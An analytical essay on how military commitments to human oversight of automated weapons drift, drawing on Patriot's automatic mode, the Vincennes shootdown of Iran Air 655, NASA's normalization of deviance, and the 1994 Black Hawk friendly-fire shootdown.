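# How organizational commitments to human oversight drift under operational pressure

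## What a promise of human oversight says and how it can change

Human oversight of a weapon means that a person decides what the weapon does, or can at least stop it. Armed forces have long promised such oversight for weapons that can fire by themselves, and the promise has been tested longest in air and missile defence. The US Army fielded the Patriot missile system in January 1984 with two settings. In semi-automatic mode the operator must authorize each shot, while in automatic mode Patriot fires unless the operator stops it. Any promise about who decides therefore depends on the setting, and on the people, orders and habits around it. Drift occurs when the gap between a promise and its meaning or practice grows although nobody with authority openly decided that it should.

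### How an engagement runs

The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defence divides an engagement, an attempt to shoot down a target, into six steps. Sensors scan the airspace and detect an object. Crew and computers track and identify it, then work out what it threatens and which launcher should fire. The unit fires, then assesses whether to fire again.

A mistake in identification affects every later step. The crew has to determine what kind of object it is seeing, whether it is real or a decoy, and whose it is. Ownership can be hard to determine because friendly and enemy countries may fly the same type of aircraft. Ballistic missiles are easier to identify because of their trajectory.

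Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, describes in *Patriot Wars* where people enter this sequence. After the radar detects and classifies an object, people add information the radar cannot supply, apply the rules and judge whether the target is hostile. The operator can still abort the missile after launch. The Army has different orders for intervening at this stage. "Hold fire" stops the firing and, where the technology allows, the missiles already in the air. "Cease fire" stops the firing but lets those missiles continue. "Engage hold" keeps a system in automatic mode from firing at one specified target.

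Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, sorts arrangements for human oversight by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it continues unless the person intervenes. With the human out of the loop, nobody can watch and intervene in time. Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomy policy, is most concerned with the delay between a failure and its correction, because a longer delay lets a faulty weapon do more damage. A person in the loop can refuse the next shot, but a person on the loop has to notice the fault, understand it and act while the weapon keeps firing. That job is very different with three seconds to act than with a minute, though both count as being on the loop.

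Human oversight also depends on which person holds engagement authority, the right to order or permit a shot. This authority starts with the joint force commander, who can delegate it downwards. Under what the Army calls centralized control, a higher headquarters must authorize each engagement. Under decentralized control, headquarters monitors engagements and steps in by exception, so a crew can be in the loop while its headquarters is only on the loop. The manual uses "autonomous operations" for a different case, in which a unit has lost all contact with headquarters and its commander decides alone. For the Avenger, a short-range missile launcher, and C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, the Army delegates the decision to the lowest level available because there is no time to ask for permission.

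### Where a commitment lives

A commitment is most durable in a statute, which only new legislation can change. Hawley quotes one that bars federal agencies from funding certain defences against strategic missiles if they could open fire without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority."

A directive ranks below statute and sets policy for the whole department. The central one here is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which then-Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a human in the loop. Under the *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) of the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, the responsible office circulates any substantive change to the other offices it affects, which can formally object. Lawyers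 also review the text. If an objection remains unresolved, the official who approves the change must receive both sides of the disagreement in writing. The Secretary can bypass this process by setting policy in a memorandum, provided the department publishes it. The President can also set a deadline for changes. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for a review every year.

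Doctrine sets out how forces should fight. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff directs the writing of joint doctrine, such as the Joint Chiefs' *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2012), but the services bargain hard over it because they have to work under it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Gains in the Doctrine Wars* recounts that joint doctrine on this subject once took seven years, and that the services were fighting over single words at the end.

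Rules of engagement set out when forces may shoot. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for military lawyers, explains that the Defense Secretary approves the standing rules, and that measures loosening a restriction generally belong to the President, the Secretary or the top regional commanders. Commanders further down may only tighten the rules, and must report it when they restrict rules the Secretary approved. This seems to protect human oversight well where a restriction exists, but where nobody has imposed one, a commander may generally use any available weapon without asking first. The rules also cannot take away a unit commander's right to self-defence.

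The area air defence commander or a delegate sets how freely units may fire in a given place at a given time. "Weapons hold" allows fire only in self-defence or on higher orders, "weapons tight" only at targets identified as hostile, and "weapons free" at anything not positively identified as friendly.

A supplier can also write a commitment into a contract by selling software on condition that the military will not use it in certain ways. Such a promise lasts only while both parties want the deal. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads NSPM-11 as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit government use. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a narrower trigger for ending contracts, a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policy, and adds that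 waivers may last at most a year.

The switch setting comes last. The crew can change it in a moment, without a signature or legal review, and it most directly affects whether a person must act before a missile launches.

### What operational pressure is

Operational pressure is anything in the work itself that makes the promise hard to keep. Short warning is the most obvious example. Hawley considers a ballistic missile engagement too complex and too brief for people to take part directly in each step. Large numbers of targets have a similar effect. One of the Army's methods of fire, meant mainly for heavy, saturating attacks, skips the assessment step, so the shooter moves to a new target without checking what the last shot did.

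Understaffing is easier to miss. The Army lets one person cover several fire-control functions when the pace of combat permits, and in light to moderate fighting one person may handle both identification and fire control. This is sensible unless the pace picks up and no second person is added.

Pressure also comes from a competitor's speed and from an organization's own leaders. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, who rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat." Two months later, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described a memo on a proposed headquarters for the military's drones, with a target of initial capability by October 1, 2027. Creating the command requires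 legislation, but according to the memo, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. Although the memo, as Vincent describes it, does not cover who approves a shot, it shows how a deadline can shift a decision from legislation to delegation, which is faster.

### Five ways a promise can change

Take an invented rule for a missile battery: "An operator approves every shot."

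Headquarters may rewrite the promise to read "An operator supervises every engagement". The battery's operator then moves from in the loop to on the loop, on a date that anyone with access can look up. The Pentagon, for example, publicly announced its 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) gave advances in technology, a changed department and a changed security environment as the reasons, and described the directive's core as unchanged. Readers can check that description by comparing the two versions.

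The wording of a promise can also stay the same while people reinterpret it. Everyone involved can then report compliance and believe it. "Approves" may come to include not objecting. "Shot" may come to mean a whole raid, so that one press of a button covers twenty missiles. "Operator" may come to mean the officer who turned on automatic mode that morning.

Vague wording makes a promise easy to reinterpret. Hawley writes that the requirement of "positive human control" over such systems has never had a clear definition, and that developers and users confidently declare it met even when it amounts to little more than "a warm body" at the console. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) makes the same complaint about "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*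 finds that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, so two officials can agree on a sentence while having different weapons in mind. Reinterpretation can also broaden a promise. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that selects targets should count as part of the weapon. On the narrower reading, which excludes that software, an operator could approve every shot without having chosen any of the targets.

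A promise of human oversight can cover less as its exceptions grow. Headquarters might add "except against ballistic missiles" for good reason, then exempt cruise missiles, and later drones after dark. If the exceptions covered 5 percent of shots at the start and cover 90 percent now, the rule still holds, but only for the remaining 10 percent. An exception can also widen without any change to its text. For example, self-defence applies against an imminent use of force, but according to the *Rules of Engagement* chapter, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and forces at any level may decide whether a use of force is imminent.

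Practice can also depart from the text. For example, after a missile arrives sooner than anyone expected one night, the night crew might leave the system in automatic from then on. This differs from rereading the rule because the crew would admit, if asked, that they were breaking it. Until someone asks them or checks the logs, headquarters will continue to believe that the crew follows the rule.

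Oversight can weaken while the text and the procedure stay the same, and this change is the hardest to see. The system still waits for the operator to press the button, and the log records a human approval for every shot. But the prompts may now come every four seconds, the operator may have practised only rote drills, or the machine may have been right so often that checking it feels pointless. Psychologists call this last problem automation bias. Hawley concluded from Patriot that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and is no longer sure what adequate training for supervising such a system would be.

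### Telling drift from revision

Some of these changes are proper revisions rather than drift. A fair test is whether someone with the authority to make the change decided on it openly and gave reasons and evidence. Suppose the battery's commander has authority over the rule, measures how long approval takes, finds that it exceeds the warning time for ballistic missiles, writes an exception and reports it to superiors. The commander has revised the rule. If the night crew makes the same change by flipping the switch, it is drift, even if the crew is right about the timing. The test covers only how a change was made, so a commander can pass it and still have made a reckless decision.

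Changing a commitment openly cannot always mean changing it in public, since much of the standing rules of engagement is secret. A workable standard is that people in a position to object see the change beforehand. The Pentagon already applies the same coordination requirements to classified directives as to unclassified ones. A memorandum from the Secretary may meet that standard only in part. It is authorized and published, but perhaps no office had a chance to object.

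The test is harder to apply to accumulated exceptions, because ten of them, each properly signed, can add up to an arrangement that nobody chose. The test therefore has to cover the total as well as each exception. An annual review of the kind the President ordered for Directive 3000.09 could do this, if the reviewers count how much firing the exceptions now cover.

More automation is not necessarily a failure. Hawley, who strongly criticizes the Army's use of Patriot, still thinks that defence against a mass of incoming ballistic missiles clearly requires a high level of automation, and warns that operators who trust the machine too little can be overwhelmed. Requiring separate approval for every shot in such an attack might keep the promise of human oversight but prevent the battery from protecting what it was there to defend.

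Commitments can also become stricter, sometimes making a weapon less effective. After Patriot units shot down two aircraft in 2003, one allied and one American, the Air Force barred them from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get authorization, and Hawley judges that the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Arms Control Association reports that it would also require a way to stop the weapon, records of how systems select targets, and a repository of failures and near misses. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

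## Patriot and Aegis from design to the 1991 Gulf War

When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance to units was not to use its automatic mode. This guidance had a sound technical basis, because engineers had borrowed the mode's logic from a weapon with a very different job. Crews nevertheless used the mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it after the war.

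### Where Patriot's automatic mode came from

American air defence was moving towards automation long before Patriot. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) traces the start of this shift to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and says the threat of atomic attack from the air accelerated it. Cost was another reason. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) explain in *The Human Side of Automation* that gun crews could fill the sky with shells, but missiles were too expensive for that, so someone had to choose the unit best placed to fire one or two. An Army command system called Missile Minder could recommend which unit should take which target, and could issue the orders itself if the operators let it. Patriot moved some of that decision-making into the weapon.

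In semi-automatic mode, Patriot was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the earlier missile system. Automatic mode was a much bigger jump. Hawley, who worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s, once asked an engineer at the main contractor where its engagement logic came from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, the first operational US defence against ballistic missiles, deployed only briefly in the 1970s.

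Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. After a person gave the go-ahead, the computer ran most of the battle. That was reasonable because few friendly objects fly that high and commanders in a nuclear war would accept very high risks. Patriot works much lower, in airspace it may share with friendly fighters and airliners. It has far more chances to misidentify an object, and a mistake can kill the people it is supposed to protect.

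Hawley's early work supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its logic was "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. For example, a hypothetical rule might classify anything diving steeply at the battery as a missile. That rule might never fail at the edge of space, but at lower altitudes it would misclassify a friendly aircraft diving toward the battery to escape an enemy. A person with enough time and skill might work out what the pilot was doing.

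Patriot's two modes correspond roughly to steps five and six of a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. The scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. At step five the computer acts if the operator approves, and at step six it gives the operator a limited time to veto. The scale does not capture how little an operator could do in Patriot's automatic mode besides veto. Control in that mode was mostly all or nothing, with few of what Hawley calls "decision leverage points", where a person can influence the logic during an engagement.

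Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, proposed different designs. Operators could do most of the aircraft identification while the machine handled the firing, or the response could be automated for only some groups of targets. The Army paid for a simulator to try out ideas like these, but the money ran out before the last version was finished.

According to Hawley, Patriot had the mode because it was available from Safeguard and might prove useful in some Cold War situations. Some people in the Army wanted it to be the preferred way to operate. The 1984 guidance restricted its use instead but left the switch in place, so the restriction held only as long as crews and commanders followed it.

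Semi-automatic mode was also weaker protection than it appeared. In the 1994 paper, Hawley complained that operators were making keyboard entries and flipping switches in response to decisions the machine had already made. This gave decision-makers the impression that people had a meaningful role. Having operators in the loop satisfied the guidance whether or not they were exercising judgment.

### Aegis and conditions written in advance

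The Navy's counterpart was Aegis, a combat system that connects a warship's long-range radar to its computers, displays and missiles. RCA, an electronics company, won the main contract in 1969. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on how software contributes to military accidents, describes Aegis as capable of high levels of automation, from tracking a target to the firing sequence.

How much a crew leaves to a ship's combat system depends on the system's mode and on what the Navy calls doctrine. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, distinguishes manual, semiautomatic and automatic modes. It describes doctrine as settings that people enter by hand to select and adjust the system's automatic reactions to threats, a narrower sense of the word than the doctrine that tells forces how to fight. Aegis ships had such settings by 1988, when investigators of the accident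 described below checked which ones a crew had entered and enabled.

An entry of this kind works like a conditional order. In a hypothetical example, a captain might enter an order to engage any unidentified object that is within 15 miles, flying below 1,000 feet and closing faster than 500 knots. The captain decides hours or days beforehand to engage a type of object, and the computer only checks whether the object on the radar belongs to that type. Captains can write narrower conditions near a busy airport than in open ocean. The weakness is that they have to foresee what else might meet the conditions.

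Patriot also ran on rules, but Hawley noted in 1994 that engineers had built many of them into the software, where operators could not see them. Unlike a captain who writes the conditions, Patriot's operators might therefore not know which rules the system was following.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire and turned the firing key, so a rule requiring a person to approve every shot would not have prevented it.

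The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the seven-minute flight from the ship's data tapes. The tapes contradicted what the crew had told the captain on every important point.

| | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew told the captain |
|---|---|---|
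| Identity | A civilian transponder code | A code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Altitude | A steady climb, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | A rapid descent towards the ship |
| Route | Inside the assigned air corridor | A turn off the route into an attack |

The crew was under severe pressure. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had made the ship heel over. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that holiday weekend, and Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, the military and civilian airport from which the airliner took off. The Navy had also stressed to commanders that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them first. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history command, adds in *The Fog of War* that the captain caused some of this pressure himself by chasing the gunboats into Iranian waters against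 standing orders.

The misidentification probably began with a setting on a device that reads aircraft transponders. An operator had pointed the device at Bandar Abbas, and it did not automatically follow the airliner after take-off. It picked up a military code once, perhaps from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced an F-14. One officer suggested the contact might be a commercial aircraft. According to Cox, a sailor checked the airline schedule but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the airport was in another time zone and the airliner had left 27 minutes late.

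The false descent is harder to explain. A petty officer kept reporting, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was losing altitude, although the readout at that station would have shown it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air threats sat directly in front of a console with a readout but passed the reports on without checking it. "I had no reason to doubt them," the adviser told the investigators. Rogers was watching the gunboats on the large screens, which could not show altitude in real time. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers had declined to fire because it was emitting none of the signals expected of a fighter. Once it came within ten miles, less than a minute was left to decide.

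A Navy medical team suggested that the reports of a descent might be explained by "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure they are watching an attack can reject information that does not fit. *Machine Failing* puts more weight on the design. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had used earlier systems in combat, had argued in the 1970s for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA left it out, so operators had to compare altitude readings over time and do the arithmetic themselves during a fight. The article notes that the official report never mentions RCA.

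A third explanation involves the track number that Aegis gives each aircraft. Aegis had changed the airliner's number to match the one used by another ship, USS Sides. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about the old number, which the computer had by then given to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier, so he received correct information about the wrong aircraft. *Machine Failing* treats this as possible rather than settled, and mentions that operators may instead have misread the falling distance as falling altitude.

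These explanations are compatible. A crew that expects an attack is more likely to misread a display, and a poor display gives it less chance of noticing the mistake. The inquiry's reviewers treated Aegis as having worked as designed because its data were accurate. That is a low standard for a system meant to help people decide in seconds. However, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended redesigning the displays so that the captain could find crucial information more easily.

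Crowe doubted that the F-14 label had been decisive. Without it, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and he thought the crew would probably have acted the same way. If so, the default label was a major cause of the shootdown, because it meant the airliner was presumed hostile until it proved that it was harmless. The airliner never answered the radio warnings. Cox notes that its pilot may not have heard them, or may not have realized that they were meant for the airliner.

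The way Captain Rogers organized his command had also removed some of the checks on his decision. He practised "command by negation", in which subordinates proceed unless the commander overrules them, so he depended heavily on what they reported. He had also made the ship's best air-defence officer his chief adviser, which left a much less experienced officer in the old post. General George Crist, the regional commander, judged this a sound decision at the time, but wrote that in hindsight it had in effect removed a second check on the information.

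David Carlson, captain of the nearby USS Sides, watched the same aircraft climb, saw no sign of a fighter's radar and correctly concluded that it was an airliner. Cox writes that Carlson did not pass this on because Vincennes had Aegis and presumably had a better picture. This resembles automation bias, except that the system Carlson deferred to was on another ship. The crew aboard Vincennes, meanwhile, overlooked what that system was showing them.

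Crowe's first public account repeated the crew's version. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe said the aircraft was diving and outside its usual corridor. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew a letter of censure against the chief adviser. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

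### Scuds and the switch to automatic

Starting in 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles. Iraq fired Scuds, a crude missile of this type, during the 1991 Gulf War. Semi-automatic mode did not give crews enough help to engage such fast missiles, so they switched to automatic.

The need was real, and it differed from the one the 1984 guidance had addressed. Hawley's early objection concerned aircraft, so an exception for ballistic missiles, which are easier to identify, was defensible. But coalition aircraft were flying in the same war, and there were stories of Patriots nearly engaging friendly aircraft that automatic mode had misclassified or misidentified. Hawley calls these reports anecdotal, and none of the close calls ended in a shootdown.

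The apparent success against Scuds made a much stronger impression than near misses did. A near miss leaves no wreckage and may not lead to an inquiry, so it can be easy to forget when successful interceptions are on television. By Hawley's account, the Army came home "very full of itself", and self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in automatic mode.

Critics soon disputed whether the interceptions had succeeded. Hawley lists their main criticisms without taking sides. In April 1992 the physicist Theodore Postol told a House committee that optical evidence indicated a high miss rate, and in September he and a co-author named Lewis published a critique of the Army's own study of Patriot's effectiveness. The Army's research laboratory still described Patriot's record against Iraqi missiles as a success in the 2005 paper by Hawley and colleagues. If the critics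 were right, the Army had come to trust automatic mode because of results it had misjudged. Either way, hitting Scuds was poor evidence that the mode could tell a friendly aircraft from an enemy one.

Patriot's failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, was beyond dispute. Near the end of the war, it failed to intercept a Scud that hit a US barracks there and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* recounts that a timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long. Practice in the field had drifted from the designers' assumptions, and they found out too late.

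After the war, the Army kept using automatic mode, but with less experienced and less trained crews. Hawley reports that later tests produced some of the same kinds of incident as the war, and that the Army did not act on them. An open decision to allow automatic mode against ballistic missiles would have revised the 1984 guidance. But Hawley describes no review in which the Army asked whether its original reasons still applied to aircraft, or whether less experienced crews could supervise the mode. By his account, a reasonable response to Scuds drifted into a general habit of trusting automatic mode.

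In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) draw on a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and a closer study of accidents to argue that decades of use have created an unspoken norm under which a minimal human role counts as appropriate. Patriot's history supports much of this argument, though the norm was not entirely unspoken. According to Hawley, the Army's stance before 2003 was that crews should trust the system without question, and people in the Army had been arguing for automatic mode since before 1984.

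### The 1992 warning

In 1992 Hawley was working on a command-and-control project for the air defence school at Fort Bliss, Texas, and reading research on how people work with automation. Hawley concluded that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode, and said so to the people developing the system and its training, who were not persuaded. Hawley set out the argument in a paper to focus the discussion. The paper was unpublished until 2005, when Hawley and colleagues issued a version that also draws on later research, so its wording cannot all date from 1992.

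The argument starts with designers, who tend to automate whatever they can and give the operator the rest, which may not add up to a coherent job. The operator then mostly watches. Even motivated people struggle to watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when little is happening, and automation bias makes them less likely to check the machine. When something goes wrong, they are slow to notice it and to work out what to do. Over the years they also lose the skills they would need to take over.

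Automation therefore often requires more training, but the Army reduced training after 1991. Operators have to understand how the system reaches its conclusions in order to recognize a wrong one. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. The paper also cites a warning from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that automated systems may be "riding on the skills" of people who learned the work by hand. Those people eventually leave, and their successors may never have done the work that way.

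After the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team read the paper and told Hawley that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the Iraq war. Hawley is more modest about the field, saying that specialists are good at predicting what kinds of error an automated system will produce but very poor at predicting when or how often those errors will occur.

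## Explanations of why organizations depart from their own rules

The Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode without reviewing why it had once told crews to avoid that mode. Between 1984 and 2000, researchers studying spaceflight, shipping and friendly fire tried to explain how competent organizations make changes like this, usually without intending to. They disagree about what an observer would have seen before an accident and whether anyone could have prevented it.

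### How NASA came to accept damage

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. According to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a teaching page on accident theory, engineers had found damage to the seals on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, although the design goal was no joint failures.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the launch was a mistake, and that NASA's managers had not knowingly broken safety rules to keep to their schedule. She attributed the decision to "the normalization of deviance", a process that repeats from flight to flight. Engineers find unexpected damage to the shuttle's booster seals and formally record it as a possible danger. They study it and conclude that the seals can tolerate it, managers accept the risk, and the shuttle returns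 safely from its next flight. Engineers then compare any new damage with what they accepted last time instead of with the original design. Each comparison seems reasonable, but over several years the standard can move far from that design.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why so many warnings about the space shuttle had so little effect. A flight with little or no damage often followed a bad one, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some damage occurred in such unusual conditions that engineers did not expect it to recur. Eventually damage became so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

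Schedule pressure also played a part, though a subtler one than people supposed. NASA grounded the shuttle to repair obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but would not spend the same time and money thoroughly analyzing an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to survive.

Before every launch, NASA held a four-level review that was open to all and deliberately adversarial. The review did not stop the flights, because senior reviewers depended on the project engineers' own analysis of the risk. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy". The way NASA divided up the work kept the overseers from seeing how serious the problem was, even though everyone at the agency knew about it and nobody hid it. A weapon operator who approves a target using only the system's own description of it is in much the same position as those senior reviewers.

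If Vaughan is right, an inspector looking for broken rules before the accident would have found few. The inspector would have had to read the official decisions to accept the damage, from first to last, to see how far the standard had moved.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank struck it during launch. Foam had damaged earlier flights. A few days after the accident, the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam and told reporters, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan, who worked on the investigating board's staff, writes that after Challenger, NASA had tracked every anomaly and brought astronauts into management. But it never gave its new safety office the direct authority that the Challenger commission had called for, and safety staff still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. Budget decisions by the White House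 and Congress undermined other improvements.

### Pressure towards an invisible boundary

Vaughan studied how people judge a known problem. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen, who had spent decades studying industrial safety at Denmark's Risø laboratory, asked why everyday work changes at all. He began by observing that people practically never follow rules to the letter. Someone writing an instruction usually considers one task at a time, while the worker has several to do at once, which is why civil servants can go on strike by following all their rules.

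Rasmussen pictured work as moving around inside a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and unsafe work. People constantly try small variations in how they do things, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. These variations would have no overall direction on their own, but managers push work away from economic failure, and workers look for ways to reduce their effort. Together, these pressures move work towards the safety boundary. People feel costs and fatigue every day, but they may not learn where the safety boundary is until they cross it.

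Backup protections make the boundary even harder to see, because skipping one of several checks usually has no visible effect. Suppose a missile battery stops making its own second identification check because headquarters makes one too, and nothing goes wrong. If headquarters has meanwhile started to rely on the battery's check, nobody is making the second check, and neither side can tell from its own work.

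Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium. People responsible for cargo, passengers, scheduling and the ship's operation had each tried to save money or time, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen concluded that if one mistake had not set off such an accident, another probably would have later.

If Rasmussen's theory is right, work would get cheaper and easier before an accident while the safety record stayed clean. People would also have weakened several protections at once, often in different departments. Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help for long, because people would adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He preferred to show people where the boundary of safe operation was and let them practise working near it.

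### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing all 26 people aboard. People identified the targets, decided to attack and fired the missiles, so automation played little part in the shootdown.

*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, reconstructs the shooting down of helicopters in a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. The United States and its allies were enforcing the zone to protect the Kurds. Fighters patrolled it, while an AWACS, a radar aircraft with a crew of controllers, tracked all the aircraft in it. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser.

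The helicopter pilots checked in with the AWACS and landed at Zakhu, near the edge of the zone. When they took off again, they reported heading for "Lima". The controller did not know that this meant Irbil, a town deep inside the zone, and did not look it up. The helicopters then flew among mountains that blocked the radar, and the symbol marking them as helicopters disappeared from the controllers' screens.

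The F-15s entered the zone about an hour after the helicopters. Two minutes later, the lead pilot detected something flying low and slowly. The pilot queried its electronic identification code and got the wrong answer, because the helicopters were still using the code for flights in Turkey. A second type of query produced a friendly response for about a second and then nothing, which investigators have never fully explained. When the pilot reported the contact to the AWACS, controllers said they had nothing on radar there. After the pilot reported it again, one controller confirmed a radar contact but did not mention that it might be friendly.

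The rules required the pilots to identify the aircraft by sight. Each made one pass, too fast and too far away to have much chance of seeing the American markings. The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks mounted on their sides, which made them look like the Hind, a Russian-built helicopter that Iraq flew. The pictures the Air Force had used to train its pilots were taken from the ground and showed Black Hawks without those tanks. The lead pilot checked a book of silhouettes, decided that the helicopters were Hinds and asked the other pilot to confirm. The other pilot answered "Tally two," which the lead pilot took as agreement, but the other pilot later testified that it meant only "I see two helicopters." Each pilot then fired a missile.

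One officer aboard the AWACS, the Airborne Command Element, had the authority to stop the attack. The written rules required fighter pilots to report unknown aircraft to this officer and, according to Leveson and colleagues, to wait for approval before firing. The pilots did neither, so the attack would go ahead unless the officer intervened. The accident board concluded that the officer knew about the intercept, but the officer expected the pilots to ask for guidance and gave no orders.

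GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's investigative agency, describes a warning about a week earlier, when F-15 pilots at first ignored this officer's order to break off an intercept. The director of operations responded by repeating the reporting rule orally, but the accident board did not know about that reminder. The board also cited the air commander's mistaken testimony that the officer had no authority over such encounters. The pilots' actions are less surprising if the air commander did not know who could stop an attack.

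The accident report found that briefings had also reduced the rules of engagement to a simplified version, which left some pilots unaware of what they had to consider before firing. Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* quotes the Air Force secretary, Sheila Widnall, who said in 1993 that peacekeeping flights needed no special training because "pre-mission briefings are sufficient."

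### How sensible adaptations stopped fitting together

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer and organizational researcher, attributes the shootdown to practical drift, which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

*Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) describes Snook's four stages of practical drift. Planners first write detailed rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends on the others. In daily work, most of those rules seem excessive. Units then develop easier methods, which become habits because they work. Finally, a rare situation arises in which the units do depend on one another, and each assumes that the others are following the written rules, even though it has stopped following them itself.

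Several of the arrangements over Iraq fit this description. Fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before anyone else entered, but helicopters went to Zakhu so often that they had an official exception, which nobody told the fighter pilots about. Controllers were supposed to transfer aircraft entering the zone to a colleague who handled traffic there, but they skipped the transfer for helicopters, probably because most helicopter flights stayed near the edge and soon left. The helicopters also stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. The operation's commander said this was a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The fighters could have switched to a compatible setting, but their orders did not list Black Hawks among the aircraft that required it.

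The commander had reason to think all this was working. The leader of the F-16 squadron he flew with had made a special effort to get the helicopter schedules, and the commander assumed that the F-15 pilots received them too. An experienced crew was also aboard the AWACS to help the new controllers, who were working together for the first time that day. But one member of that crew was taking a break in the galley, and another had gone to read and nap.

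The exception for helicopters is a hard case for any definition of drift. Someone with authority had approved it, so it was a revision of the rule. But the pilots whose safety check it undermined did not know about it and could not object. An observer would have to compare the units' practices to find this kind of problem before an accident, since each practice might look sensible on its own.

Snook blamed the missed transfer partly on a broken computer terminal that kept the two controllers from sitting next to each other, but Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers normally skipped the transfer for helicopters even when they sat side by side. They also put more weight than Snook did on poor discipline. F-15 pilots had caused so many close calls that commanders held a safety meeting about the problem a week before the shootdown. Officials told GAO that rivalry with F-16 pilots had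 become intense, and one thought it might explain the rush to shoot. Practical drift therefore explains the confusion over the helicopters better than it explains the pilots' haste, which their superiors already knew was a problem.

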